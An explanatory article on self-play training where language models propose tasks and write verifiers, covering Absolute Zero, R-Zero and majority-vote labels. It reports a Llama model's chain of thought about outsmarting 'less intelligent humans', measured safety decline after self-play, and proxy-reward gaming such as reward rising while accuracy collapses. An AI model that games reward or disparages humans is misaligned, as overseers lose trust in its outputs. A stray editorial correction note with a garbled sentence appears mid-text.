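# Self-play in which language models propose their own tasks and write their own verifiers

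## How a model can set its own tasks

Self-play for language models is a family of training methods in which a model practises on problems written by the model or a copy of it. In most training on practice problems, the problems come from people. Here, one role of the model (the proposer) writes a task, another (the solver) attempts it, and a verifier decides which attempts are right. Training then uses the results to adjust the parameters, the numbers that determine how the model performs both roles. Most of the work dates from 2025 and 2026 and covers mathematics, programming, tool use and formal proof. The main published experiments train models of 32 billion parameters or fewer, which is small compared with the strongest commercial systems.

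The names of the roles vary between papers. The proposer may be called a challenger, conjecturer or questioner, and the solver an executor. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) distinguish the roles by output in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*. The proposer produces tasks, the solver produces solutions, and the verifier produces the feedback used as the training signal.

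### One turn of the loop

Suppose the model writes a short Python function that sorts a list of numbers and adds up every second one, along with a list to run it on. A Python interpreter runs the function and records the output, 17. The model then switches to the role of solver, in which it gets the function and the list but not the output, and has to work out the result in text without running any code. It samples eight attempts, called rollouts. Three of them give the answer 17, so the task has a solve rate of three eighths. Training makes the text of those three rollouts more likely and the text of the other five less likely. The model also earns a reward as the task's proposer. This reward is computed from the solve rate and is higher for a task like this one than for a task the solver always or never gets right. The slightly changed model then starts the next turn.

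*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on tasks of this kind. The example also shows why a model might be able to teach itself at all. Writing a function and running it is easy, but predicting its output by reasoning is hard. Liu and colleagues argue that in many domains, proposing and checking tasks is often much easier than solving them, so a model can set and mark exercises that it cannot yet do reliably. All the roles still draw on the same knowledge, since they start from the same pretrained weights.

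Systems differ in whether the proposer and solver share a model and whether both are trained. *Absolute Zero* uses a single network for both roles and changes only the prompt. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also uses one network, which it trains to plant bugs in real code repositories and then repair them. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts two separate models from the same weights and trains them in turn, freezing one while the other learns. *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (Zhou, Levine and colleagues, 2025) keeps the proposer fixed and trains only the solver. This is simpler and more stable, but a fixed proposer cannot adjust its tasks as the solver improves.

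### The dependence on human-made problems

This kind of self-play builds on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In reinforcement learning, a model tries things, and training strengthens whatever earns reward. For language models, the reward used to come mostly from a reward model, a second network that learns to predict which answers people prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training a family of open language models, introduced the name RLVR for a simpler method, in which a program checks the answer and gives a fixed reward if it is correct (10 points in *Tulu 3*) and nothing otherwise.

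The program needs known answers or tests to check against, and people supply them. The *Tulu 3* training set held 7,473 school-level word problems and 7,500 harder mathematics problems, each with a known answer, plus 14,973 instructions with constraints that a purpose-written function could test. *DAPO* (2025), a reinforcement learning system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, used 17,000 mathematics problems scraped from the web and competition sites and annotated by hand. The answers came in too many formats for a program to compare reliably, so *DAPO* used a model to rewrite the questions so that each answer was a whole number. For example, if the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the new question asked for a + b + c.

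Tasks for agents that use software take more work to create, because each one needs a working environment and a grader that is hard to cheat. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at start-ups that sell such tasks. The tasks usually cost $200 to $2,000 each, though a few complex ones cost about $20,000.

Zhao and colleagues give two reasons to stop depending on expert-written problems. The supply may not keep up with ever larger training runs, and a system that surpassed humans would learn little from problems they wrote. They acknowledge that the second reason is hypothetical. The first has better evidence, though task prices alone don't establish it. Barber and Denain cite an estimate that training on a single task uses about $2,400 of computing, more than most tasks cost to buy. Their interviewees complained about quality, saying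 it is hard to produce many tasks while keeping each one solvable, correctly graded and free of loopholes. Self-play removes the limit on quantity almost by definition, but whether it helps with quality depends on the verifier and on what the proposer's reward encourages.

### Why a task has to be neither too easy nor too hard

Most of these systems update the model with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older standard method, PPO, trains an additional network, often as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward to expect, so that each attempt counts as better or worse than expected. GRPO drops that network. It samples a group of attempts at the same task and uses the group's average score as the expectation. The weight on attempt *i*, known as its advantage, is

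A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

where r_i is the attempt's own reward. A positive advantage makes every word of that attempt more likely, and a negative one makes every word less likely. With eight attempts, and a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the arithmetic comes out as follows.

| Correct out of 8 | Group average | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
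|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | none to score |

When all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, each one scores exactly the group average, so every advantage is zero and the task doesn't change the model. (The formula would divide zero by zero in these cases, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator.) *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that the model can still change in the many set-ups that include a KL penalty, a separate term that pulls the model back toward a reference version of itself whatever the scores are. This penalty carries no information about the task.

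The signal rises smoothly as the number of successes goes from zero to four out of eight, then falls smoothly back. The absolute values of the eight advantages sum to 8.0 for a task with four successes, 5.3 for one with a single success, and zero for one with none or eight. In *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) derive the general version for a GRPO variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, showing that the size of the update scales with the standard deviation of the reward. The update therefore vanishes as the model approaches always right or always wrong on a prompt, which is why they describe GRPO as a natural curriculum.

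Whether a task is too hard depends partly on how many attempts the solver gets. If the solver succeeds 5% of the time, a group of eight attempts contains no success about two times in three, while a group of 64 contains none only about 4% of the time. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) is motivated by the inefficiency of giving every question eight attempts, which is more than easy questions need and can still produce no success on difficult ones. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed considered a task usable only if the solver passed at least 2 or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts.

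This arithmetic gives another reason to use self-play, and I think it is a stronger reason than the price of tasks. *DAPO* measured the effect.

[Correction: please delete the one-sentence paragraph just above, which is garbled. The section continues here.]

The same arithmetic gives another reason for self-play. As a model improves on a fixed set of problems, it solves more of them on every attempt, and those problems stop contributing to training. *DAPO* reports this effect and counters it by discarding every prompt with a solve rate of 0 or 1 and sampling more until the batch is full. Adding that step raised the score on a competition mathematics test from 42 to 50. This works only while useful problems remain, and a proposer can in principle keep writing new ones.

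Not every scheme follows the GRPO rule. Zhou and colleagues reinforce successful attempts without subtracting a group average, so a task the solver always gets right still affects training. Mixed results also don't guarantee that a task teaches anything useful. For example, a solver asked to predict a coin toss will be right about half the time no matter how long it trains. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) describes a related weakness, in which the only correct answer in a group gets a very large weight even if the model reached it by luck.

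### Problem, answer and check

A complete task has up to three parts: the problem, a reference answer, and a procedure that compares an attempt with the answer or tests it directly. A model that makes its own training data may write some or all of these parts. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* that a proposer would in principle have to supply the scoring rule along with the problem. Their own proposer avoids this by writing theorems in Lean, a formal language whose compiler checks any proof. In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) include open-ended tasks with no single right answer, and train a judge model alongside the other two roles. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents CURE, a system in which one model writes both programs and the unit tests that check them.

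| System | Problem | Reference answer | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLVR, as in *Tulu 3* | People | People | Fixed program |
| Absolute Zero, Zhao and colleagues | Model | Python, by running the model's code | Fixed comparison in Python |
| R-Zero, Huang and colleagues | Model | Majority vote among the solver's answers | Fixed comparison |
| J-Zero, Chu and colleagues | Model | None | Judge model, trained in the loop from an existing reward model |
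| Self-Guided Self-Play, Bailey and colleagues | Model, prompted with an unsolved theorem | None | Lean compiler |
| Self-play SWE-RL, Wei and colleagues | Model, as a bug in a real repository | None needed; the original code is one known fix | The repository's tests, run by a script the model writes |
| Self-Challenging Agents, Zhou and colleagues | Model | Model, as an example solution | Model, as a verification function |
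| CURE | Neither role writes it | No reference code | Model, as unit tests |

A wrong reference answer trains the solver to repeat the mistake. A faulty checking program can reject good work or accept bad work, so Zhou and colleagues require the proposer to supply three failure cases that the program must reject. When Lean is the verifier, it rejects wrong proofs, but the theorem may still be pointless.

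### How this differs from chess and Go

The term "self-play" comes from games. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program from 2017, reached superhuman play in chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, and Wei and colleagues stress that its only input was the rules. The rules determined which moves were legal and who had won, so neither player could gain by changing the task. The difficulty also adjusted automatically, because each player always faced an opponent of equal strength.

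Unlike a board game, self-play between a proposer and a solver has no rules that separate a good question from a bad one. If the two played only to beat each other, the proposer could win every time by setting an impossible task. Designers therefore write a reward that serves as a proxy for how useful a task is to the solver, and the proposer learns to maximise that proxy. Results from board games provide little evidence of how well this works.

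### Earlier versions of the idea

Machines that invent their own problems predate language models. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber described a learner with two modules that agree on an experiment and bet on its outcome, so each is rewarded for finding cases the other cannot yet predict. His PowerPlay, from 2011, searches for a new task that the current solver cannot do and a change that lets the solver do it without losing any earlier skill.

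Sukhbaatar and colleagues gave the two-role version its usual name, asymmetric self-play, in 2017. One agent acts in an environment, and a second then tries to reach the same end state. Zhou and colleagues explain that the reward pushes the first agent toward behaviour that is hard to imitate. But the first agent cannot easily set an impossible task, because it sets the task by doing it. The example solution in Self-Challenging Agents serves much the same purpose.

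Haluptzok, Bowers and Kalai introduced language models to this approach in 2022, using programming puzzles. Each puzzle is a short Python function that returns "true" for a correct answer, so the problem contains its own check. A model wrote puzzles and solutions, the interpreter filtered out the solutions that failed, and the same model then trained on the rest. "Learning formal mathematics from intrinsic motivation" (2024), by Poesia and colleagues, describes an agent that starts with only axioms, proposes conjectures, tries to prove them, and learns to favour those that are hard for it but still provable.

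## Absolute Zero: answers computed by running code

In the Absolute Zero Reasoner, which Zhao and colleagues released in May 2025, the proposer writes a program *p* and an input *i*, and a Python interpreter runs the program to get the output *o* = *p*(*i*). The solver is given two parts of the triplet (*p*, *i*, *o*) and has to work out the third, which is the output in deduction tasks, the input in abduction tasks, and the program in induction tasks.

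### One program, three tasks

The function from the earlier example, which sorts a list and adds up every second number, can serve for all three.

```python
def f(numbers):
    ordered = sorted(numbers)
    return sum(ordered[::2])
```

For the input [7, 2, 9, 4, 6], the function sorts the list to [2, 4, 6, 7, 9], picks out 2, 6 and 9, and returns 17.

In the deduction task, already described, the solver has to predict the 17. The verifier compares the prediction with the stored output as Python values, not as text, so the sets {1, 2} and {2, 1} count as the same answer.

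In the abduction task, the solver gets the function and the number 17 and has to find an input that produces it. Many lists give 17, so the solver can't tell which one the proposer used. The verifier therefore runs the function on the solver's input and accepts it if the result is 17. The list [5, 8, 12] passes, since 5 + 12 = 17, and so does [17], which takes almost no thought to find. Accepting any valid input is the only fair rule, but it means an abduction task can be much easier than the proposer's input suggests.

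Induction tasks need more than one example, since many programs would fit a single input and output. The proposer takes a program from the system's store and writes ten inputs for it, plus a short message to the solver. The interpreter computes the ten outputs. The solver then sees five of the pairs and the message, and has to write a program that gives the right outputs for the other five inputs.

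Suppose the five visible pairs are [5] → 5, [1, 3] → 1, [4, 4, 4] → 8, [1, 2, 3, 4] → 4 and [2, 4, 6, 7, 9] → 17. These lists are already sorted, so a program that skips the sorting step matches all five. It fails if the hidden pairs include [3, 1] → 1, because without sorting it returns 3. A program that memorises the five visible answers fails too. A message such as "the order of the list makes no difference" would point the solver toward sorting. The prompt forbids the proposer from putting the program itself in the message, but the validity checks don't restrict what the message says.

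### How the store of programs grows

Training can begin from a single triplet whose program is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. Zhao and colleagues say the model could start without that triplet. Before training, the model writes new programs and inputs until it has four batches' worth of valid triplets. These go into two buffers, one for deduction and one for abduction. The model then writes inputs and messages for some of the programs to fill a third buffer, for induction.

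The proposer's prompt for each new deduction or abduction task includes six past triplets, drawn with equal probability from the relevant buffer, and an instruction to produce something different. The prompt describes the task as an "I.Q. test" for a test subject. It also contains instructions to write programs that take many steps to trace, with trees, graphs and dynamic programming among the suggested ingredients. Sampling with equal probability was the simplest choice, and it also turned out to be safer, because Zhao and colleagues saw signs of collapse when they favoured recent triplets.

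A proposal has to pass three checks before it becomes a task:

- The program must run on its input without an error and return something.
- It must not use any module on a banned list, which includes `random`, `datetime`, `subprocess` and `threading`.
- It must return the same output when the interpreter runs it twice.

The third check is needed because the verifier could reject a solver that had reasoned correctly if a program's output changed from run to run. Running each program only twice saves computing time, but a program that behaves differently once in a hundred runs would usually pass. The ban on random numbers and clocks removes the most common causes of such variation. The banned list also gives some protection against harmful code, though Zhao and colleagues recommend running the programs through a separate service for better safety.

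Every valid triplet enters the buffer, even if it earned the proposer no reward. If a batch contains too few valid new tasks, the system adds old ones to fill it. The three checks show that a task has a stable answer, but a pointless program can pass them all.

### From scores to updates

Each training step updates the shared network on both roles. A batch contains 64 attempts for each combination of the two roles and three task types. The proposer earns a difficulty reward based on eight solver attempts at each new task. The reward is zero if all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail.

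The update rule differs from GRPO. Absolute Zero uses only one rollout per prompt for the update itself, so there is no group of attempts at the same question to average over. It compares each attempt with all the others in the batch that have the same role and task type:

A = (r − μ_task,role) / σ_task,role

where r is the attempt's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for that combination. This gives six separate baselines. Zhao and colleagues call the method Task-Relative REINFORCE++, after an existing algorithm that uses one baseline for the whole batch.

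Suppose the solver gets 80% of deduction tasks and 20% of induction tasks right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With a shared baseline of 50%, every right answer would have an advantage of +1 and every wrong one −1. With separate baselines, a right answer has an advantage of +0.5 in deduction and +2 in induction, so success on the harder type counts for more.

Under GRPO, a task that the solver always gets right has no effect on the model. Under this rule, each right answer to such a task still scores +0.5, because it is compared with answers to other deduction tasks and not with other attempts at the same task. Easy tasks therefore keep affecting the solver's training, and the system relies more heavily on the proposer's reward to keep them rare.

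The tasks got harder during training. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, collected 800 deduction tasks from different stages of a run and gave them all to the same two models, one with self-play training and one without. The models solved a smaller share of the tasks from later stages and wrote longer answers to them. Since the models stayed fixed, the tasks themselves must have changed. Zhao and colleagues also logged several measures of how complex and varied the programs were, and all of them rose, although none was part of the reward.

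### Results against models trained on human problems

Zhao and colleagues tested their models on three programming benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks. Their headline score is the average of the programming average and the mathematics average. The main experiments start from two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Alibaba's open model with 7 billion parameters. One is the general base model, and the other, Coder, had extra pretraining on code. The table compares the resulting models with some of those that other groups trained from the same starting points on human-curated problems.

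| Model | Starting point | Curated examples | Code | Maths | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, untrained | – | – | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| AceCoder-Rule | Coder | 22,000 | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
| Absolute Zero | Coder | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | – | – | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | Base | 8,500 | 54.0 | 38.5 | 46.3 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Base | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
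| Absolute Zero | Base | 0 | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |

The Coder version rose from 40.2 to 50.4, finishing 1.8 points above Open-Reasoner-Zero, which scored 48.6 and was the best model in the comparison trained on curated data. The claim that self-play beat training on human problems is based on this result, but the two models had different starting points. When Absolute Zero starts from the base model, as Open-Reasoner-Zero did, it scores 46.8, which is 1.8 points lower than Open-Reasoner-Zero. It scores much higher than the other models that started from Coder, but one of them, AceCoder, was trained only on programming problems and so would not be expected to improve much at mathematics.

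The combined score also favours models that do well in both mathematics and programming. Specialist mathematics models in the same comparison averaged up to 45.8 in mathematics, well above Absolute Zero's 39.1, but had lower combined scores because they were poor at programming. In programming, Absolute Zero led the best curated-data model by 0.3 points, or about one or two problems on one of the three benchmarks. The 1.8-point lead on the combined score is more reliable, but two of the mathematics tests have only 30 problems each, and every model gave a single answer per problem.

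Self-play on code seems to have roughly matched training on thousands of human problems, a striking result for a model that saw no mathematics problems in this phase of training. Most of the gain came in mathematics, where the Coder version improved by 15.2 points, compared with 5.0 in programming. The comparison models trained on curated programming problems gained an average of only 0.65 points in mathematics.

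### Larger models gained more

| Starting model | Before | After | Gain | Gain in code | Gain in maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Coder | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.7 | 3.7 | 7.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 40.2 | 50.4 | 10.2 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 40.1 | 53.3 | 13.2 | 3.6 | 22.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 19.2 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 3.4 |

Zhao and colleagues take the first three rows as an encouraging sign that the method improves with scale. The trend is clear, but three sizes of one model family are a small sample, and the starting scores look odd. Before self-play, the 14B model scored 20.2 in mathematics, below the 7B model's 23.9. On Minerva, one of the mathematics benchmarks, it scored 10.7 while the 3B model scored 18.4. It seems unlikely that the largest model knew the least mathematics. It may have had abilities that it showed on these tests only after training, in which case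 some of its 22.8-point gain is not new skill.

Other evidence supports this. Chae and colleagues found that the advantage of self-play models over their starting models shrinks or reverses when both get many attempts per problem (discussed in a later section). Wingard notes in *Reproducing Absolute Zero* that researchers had found that Qwen models improve even when trained with spurious rewards, which do not track whether an answer is right. A gain on Qwen is therefore weak evidence that the particular tasks mattered.

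The 3.2-point gain for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B is small, but it shows that the method can work outside the Qwen family. SimpleRL-Zoo trained the same Llama model on human-written mathematics problems, for a larger gain of 4.5 points. Some programming scores fell. Llama's score on MBPP+, a benchmark of short Python problems, dropped from 53.7 to 50.8. The 14B general base model dropped from 78.0 to 70.7 on HumanEval+, a similar benchmark, although its score on a third programming test rose sharply.

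Wingard's own project shows how hard it can be to get the loop started. A team of three spent about five days on a small version with a 3B model, using one family of functions based on inverses modulo a prime instead of general Python programs. Accuracy on held-out problems rose by about 10 percentage points over 200 epochs. But for roughly the first 180 epochs, the model could not format its proposals correctly, and whenever a proposal was malformed, the solver practised on problems prepared in advance. Accuracy dropped when the proposer learned the format. Most of the improvement therefore came before self-play was properly under way, so the project neither confirms nor contradicts the original result.

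### Which parts of the design matter

Zhao and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time, using the 7B general base model.

| Version | Code | Maths | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| No induction | 54.2 | 33.3 | 43.8 |
| Deduction only | 54.6 | 32.0 | 43.3 |
| No past examples shown to the proposer | 54.4 | 33.1 | 43.8 |

Removing induction tasks, removing both induction and abduction tasks, and hiding past triplets from the proposer each lowered mathematics scores by about 5 or 6 points and programming scores by at most 1 point. Removing abduction as well as induction made little difference beyond removing induction alone. Zhao and colleagues suggest that seeing past triplets leads to more varied programs. The overall score fell by just 1.4 points when the proposer still wrote tasks but only the solver was trained.

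The effects on mathematics are large enough to take seriously, but the table has only one score for each version, so it doesn't show how much they would vary between runs. Adding more task types doesn't always help. Zhao and colleagues tried a fourth, in which the solver had to predict which error a faulty program would raise, and saw no noticeable change.

The proposer often left comments in its programs explaining what the code did. Zhao and colleagues tried to make the tasks harder by deleting these comments before giving the programs to the solver, but performance fell significantly. Their explanation is that the comments act as hints, which make some otherwise impossible tasks solvable and so let the solver start learning from them. Some programs also contained global variables that revealed the answer. Removing those also lowered performance on the self-play tasks, so the final system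 leaves them in.

### What "zero data" leaves out

The paper's full title includes the phrase "Reinforced Self-play Reasoning with Zero Data". "Zero data" is accurate in the sense that the self-play loop uses no human-written problems or answers, apart from the optional identity function, and no output from a stronger model. The preprint's abstract described the model as learning without "any external data", which the version published at the NeurIPS conference narrows to external human or distillation data. Distillation means training one model on another's output.

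The loop still depends on a lot that people made. The model was pretrained on a vast amount of human text and code, and the Python interpreter supplies every answer. Zhao and colleagues also chose the three task types, wrote the prompts that describe a demanding program to the proposer, and listed the banned modules.

Pretraining appears to matter most. The general 7B model and the Coder version, which had extra pretraining on code, started with almost the same combined score (39.8 and 40.2), but after self-play they scored 46.8 and 50.4. By contrast, human-written programs in the buffer made little lasting difference. When Zhao and colleagues filled the initial buffer with problems from LeetCode, a site for practising programming interviews, the model did better on programming tests at first but levelled off at about the same score as the standard version. It also did worse in mathematics.

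So the experiment shows that a pretrained model can get better at reasoning without more human-written problems. It does not test whether a model could learn to reason without any human data.

### The "uh-oh moment"

While training Llama-3.1-8B, Zhao and colleagues found disturbing passages in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before an answer. In one, from step 132, the model wrote a plan for a "ludicrous and convoluted" Python function meant "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans." The researchers called this an "uh-oh moment" and concluded that self-improving systems of this kind still need oversight.

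The passage is less strange in context. The model was acting as proposer and had been prompted to write a program that would challenge a test subject in an I.Q. test, which is close to writing something to outsmart the reader. The model added the contempt for "less intelligent humans" itself, but a small model that randomly generates thousands of passages will sometimes write something lurid.

An anecdote isn't enough to link such passages to self-play. One would have to count how often they appear and compare that with the original Llama model and with a version that had done a similar amount of reinforcement learning on human-written problems. *Think Twice, Generate Once* (2025) reports that the original model, Llama-3.1-8B, gave unsafe responses to between 89% and 96% of the prompts in three collections of harmful requests. Answering a harmful request is different from making an unprompted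 remark about humans, but these figures suggest the model had little safety training for self-play to weaken.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They ran safety tests on four Qwen models before and after Absolute Zero training. All four gave a smaller share of safe responses afterwards on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. They also repeated the training for 200 steps on the two 7B models, testing them every ten steps, and found that safety declined gradually throughout.

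These systematic measurements make a loss of safety during Absolute Zero training much more credible than the Llama passage does, but they don't establish that self-proposed tasks are the cause. Any long period of training on code, with no reward for refusing harmful requests, might weaken a model's tendency to refuse. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to run the same tests on a Qwen model trained for as many steps on programming problems written by people.

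## R-Zero and J-Zero: answers settled by majority vote or a trained judge

Absolute Zero can grade its own tasks because a Python interpreter computes every answer, but most questions can't be answered this way. No standard program can read a competition problem written in plain English and return the answer. Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Self-Questioning Language Models* that there is no reason to trust an answer supplied by the proposer over the solver's when both roles come from the same pretrained model. In R-Zero, the solver answers each question several times, and the most common answer becomes the pseudo-label, which training treats as correct. J-Zero uses no reference answers and instead trains a judge model to score each response.

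### One round of R-Zero

R-Zero trains its two models, the proposer and the solver, in rounds. Huang and colleagues chose mathematics because its answers are objective and short enough to compare.

Each round begins with five training steps for the proposer, while the solver stays fixed. The proposer is prompted to write a new problem that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve. The solver samples ten answers to each question, and the proposer's reward is highest when half of the answers agree.

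With that reward alone, the proposer could find one good question and keep rewording it. R-Zero therefore compares all the questions in a batch using BLEU, a measure of how many short word sequences two texts share, and groups the similar ones. Each question loses reward in proportion to the size of its group. If a quarter of the batch are near-copies, each of them loses 0.25 from a maximum of 1. The comparison covers only the current batch, so the proposer can repeat a question in a later batch without penalty.

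The updated proposer then writes 8,000 questions, and the solver answers each one ten times. R-Zero keeps a question only if between three and seven of the ten answers match the most common one. This removes questions whose answers are so scattered that the question may be ambiguous or badly posed. It also removes questions that are too easy, although their labels are probably the most reliable because the answers agree most. A label can be kept with three votes out of ten, so the "majority vote" does not require a majority.

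Finally, the solver trains on the remaining questions for 15 steps using GRPO. It samples five new answers to each question and receives a reward of 1 for each answer that matches the label and 0 for any other. The next round starts from the improved solver.

### Ten answers to one question

Suppose the proposer asks how many positive whole numbers below 100 are divisible by 3 or 5, but not both. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 19 multiples of 5. Six numbers appear in both lists, so the solver has to subtract 6 twice, which gives 33 + 19 − 12 = 40. An easy mistake is to subtract 6 only once, which gives 46.

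| | Correct majority | Wrong majority |
|---|---|---|
| Ten sampled answers | six 40s, three 46s, one 52 | three 40s, six 46s, one 52 |
| Pseudo-label | 40 | 46 |
| Agreement | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Kept for training? | Yes | Yes |
| Five new answers in training | three 40s, two 46s | two 40s, three 46s |
| Advantage of each 40 | +0.82 | −1.22 |
| Advantage of each 46 | −1.22 | +0.82 |

Training on a correct majority answer makes the right method more likely, but training on a wrong one makes the mistake more likely and discourages the attempts that avoided it. R-Zero measures only how many answers agree, so in both cases the proposer earns the same reward for difficulty and the filter keeps the question.

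### Gains over three rounds

Huang and colleagues tested two Qwen models and two OctoThinker models, which other researchers built by further pretraining Llama models. The table gives average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks. The "untrained proposer" column gives the scores of a solver trained on questions from a proposer that had no training of its own.

| Model | Start | Untrained proposer | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
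|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.58 | 44.36 | 48.06 | 48.44 | 49.07 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 49.18 | 51.87 | 53.39 | 53.84 | 54.69 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 26.64 | 27.51 | 27.76 | 28.20 | 29.32 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 36.41 | 36.98 | 37.80 | 38.23 | 38.52 |

Every model improved in every round, but Qwen3-4B-Base gained 5.48 of its total 6.49 points in the first. Training the proposer gave this model 3.7 more points in that round than using an untrained one. Removing the repetition penalty lowered the mathematics score by 2.3 points. Removing the agreement filter lowered it by only 0.7 points but lowered the general reasoning score by about 6.

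The size of the improvement on general reasoning is less certain. The abstract reports 7.54 points for Qwen3-4B-Base, but the paper's table of general benchmarks shows a rise of 4.81 points, from 26.34 to 31.15. The larger figure matches a table in *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), where the overall average rises from 27.10 to 34.64. That average includes the mathematics score. It also uses a score of 37.4 for the untrained model on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. Huang and colleagues' table puts that score at 50.6, and Chu and colleagues later measured 51.7, so the 4.81-point gain is more credible.

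R-Zero can also prepare a model for training on human-labelled problems. Huang and colleagues found that the 4B model scored 2.35 points higher when it went through R-Zero before this training than when it did not.

### The labels get worse

Huang and colleagues checked the pseudo-labels for 200 questions from each round against answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The share that matched fell from 79% in the first round to 69% in the second and 63% in the third. The questions were getting harder, since the solver from the first round answered 59% of that round's questions correctly but only 47% of the third round's.

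A second check used 500 questions, with Google's Gemini as the reference. It gave lower figures for the 4B model, with 71%, 56% and 49% over the first three rounds, then 42% in the fourth. Both reference models can make mistakes, and the two checks differ by 14 points in the third round, but the figures fall steeply in both.

The 4B model's mathematics score also fell, from 49.07 to 46.52 in the fourth round, and a 0.6B model began to decline after the first. A version that used one network for both roles did worse. Its score peaked at 47.31 in the first round, and by the third only 33% of its labels were correct. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model answering its own questions becomes overconfident.

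Huang and colleagues doubt that bad labels are the main cause of the decline. The 0.6B model peaked when about 71% of its labels were correct, while the 4B model was still improving at 49%. So no single level of label accuracy triggers a decline, but worsening labels could still harm each model at a different point.

*R-Diverse* gives more direct evidence. Li and colleagues kept the majority vote but penalised questions that needed the same method as earlier ones, even if worded differently, and mixed old questions into the solver's training. The 4B model improved for five rounds and reached 52.59, while ordinary R-Zero fell back toward its starting score. Majority voting therefore doesn't always lead to a decline within five rounds, and repetitive questions probably contribute to the decline in R-Zero.

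### Adding unit tests or a code interpreter

Self-Questioning Language Models (SQLM), from Chen and colleagues, uses a majority vote for arithmetic and algebra. For programming, the proposer writes five test cases with each problem, and the solver's reward is the fraction of them its program passes.

Chen and colleagues trained models with 3 billion parameters. Accuracy rose from 79% to 95% on three-digit multiplication, from 44% to 60% on linear equations, and from 32% to 39% on programming problems. When they rewarded the solver only for putting its answer in the right format, accuracy reached 83% on multiplication and 55% on linear equations, so roughly 11 of the 16 points gained on the equations required no information about which answers were right. All these scores are the best reached during training, so they are somewhat optimistic.

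One of the paper's examples shows how a majority vote could select a wrong answer. The proposer generated the problem 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111, which equals about 235.7. The solver rounded 3.69 down to 3 and answered 235. If most attempts did the same, training would reinforce the mistake. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot correct a wrong answer the model gives consistently.

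*Agent0*, by Xia, Zeng and colleagues (2025), keeps the vote but lets the solver write and run Python code while working on a problem. The proposer earns extra reward for questions that lead the solver to use the interpreter. Labels with less agreement have less effect on training. The interpreter prevents arithmetic errors, but the solver can still write the wrong calculation. In the divisibility example, both labels had six votes, so Agent0 would give them equal weight.

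On Qwen3-8B-Base, Agent0 raised the mathematics average from 49.2 to 58.2, which the abstract describes as an 18% improvement. R-Zero reached 54.7. But the untrained model already scored 53.2 with access to the interpreter, so Agent0's training added 5.0 points, slightly less than the 5.5 that R-Zero added without a tool. Training helped the 4B model more, adding 8.3 points beyond the interpreter's effect.

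### Agreement is not truth

The main objection to voting is that it rewards a model for being consistent, whether or not it is right. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) make this precise in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* Let *p* be the probability that the model gives the majority answer, and let β be the strength of the KL penalty that holds it near its previous version. If training fully optimised the reward for agreement, the new probability would be

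p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Each full update multiplies the model's odds of giving the majority answer by e^(1/β), whether that answer is right or wrong. If that factor were 2, a probability of 60% would rise to 75%, then 86%, then 92%. A real training step moves the probability only part of the way. He et al. prove that if the majority answer never changes and every update makes it more likely, the model ends up giving that answer every time.

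They then trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the 17,000 DAPO problems, using majority votes in place of the known answers. At first, the model did at least as well as one trained on the known answers. Later, agreement among its answers kept rising while accuracy fell. Tuning delayed this collapse, but it still happened after about 1,000 steps with even the most stable settings.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reports an extreme case in which the same base model, trained with majority votes, answered "1" to almost every question by the end of training. Its reward rose from 1.35 to 2.00 while its accuracy fell from 44% to 2.4%. A modified method, which stops the reward from directly reinforcing the words of the final answer, kept accuracy close to the level reached by training with real answers.

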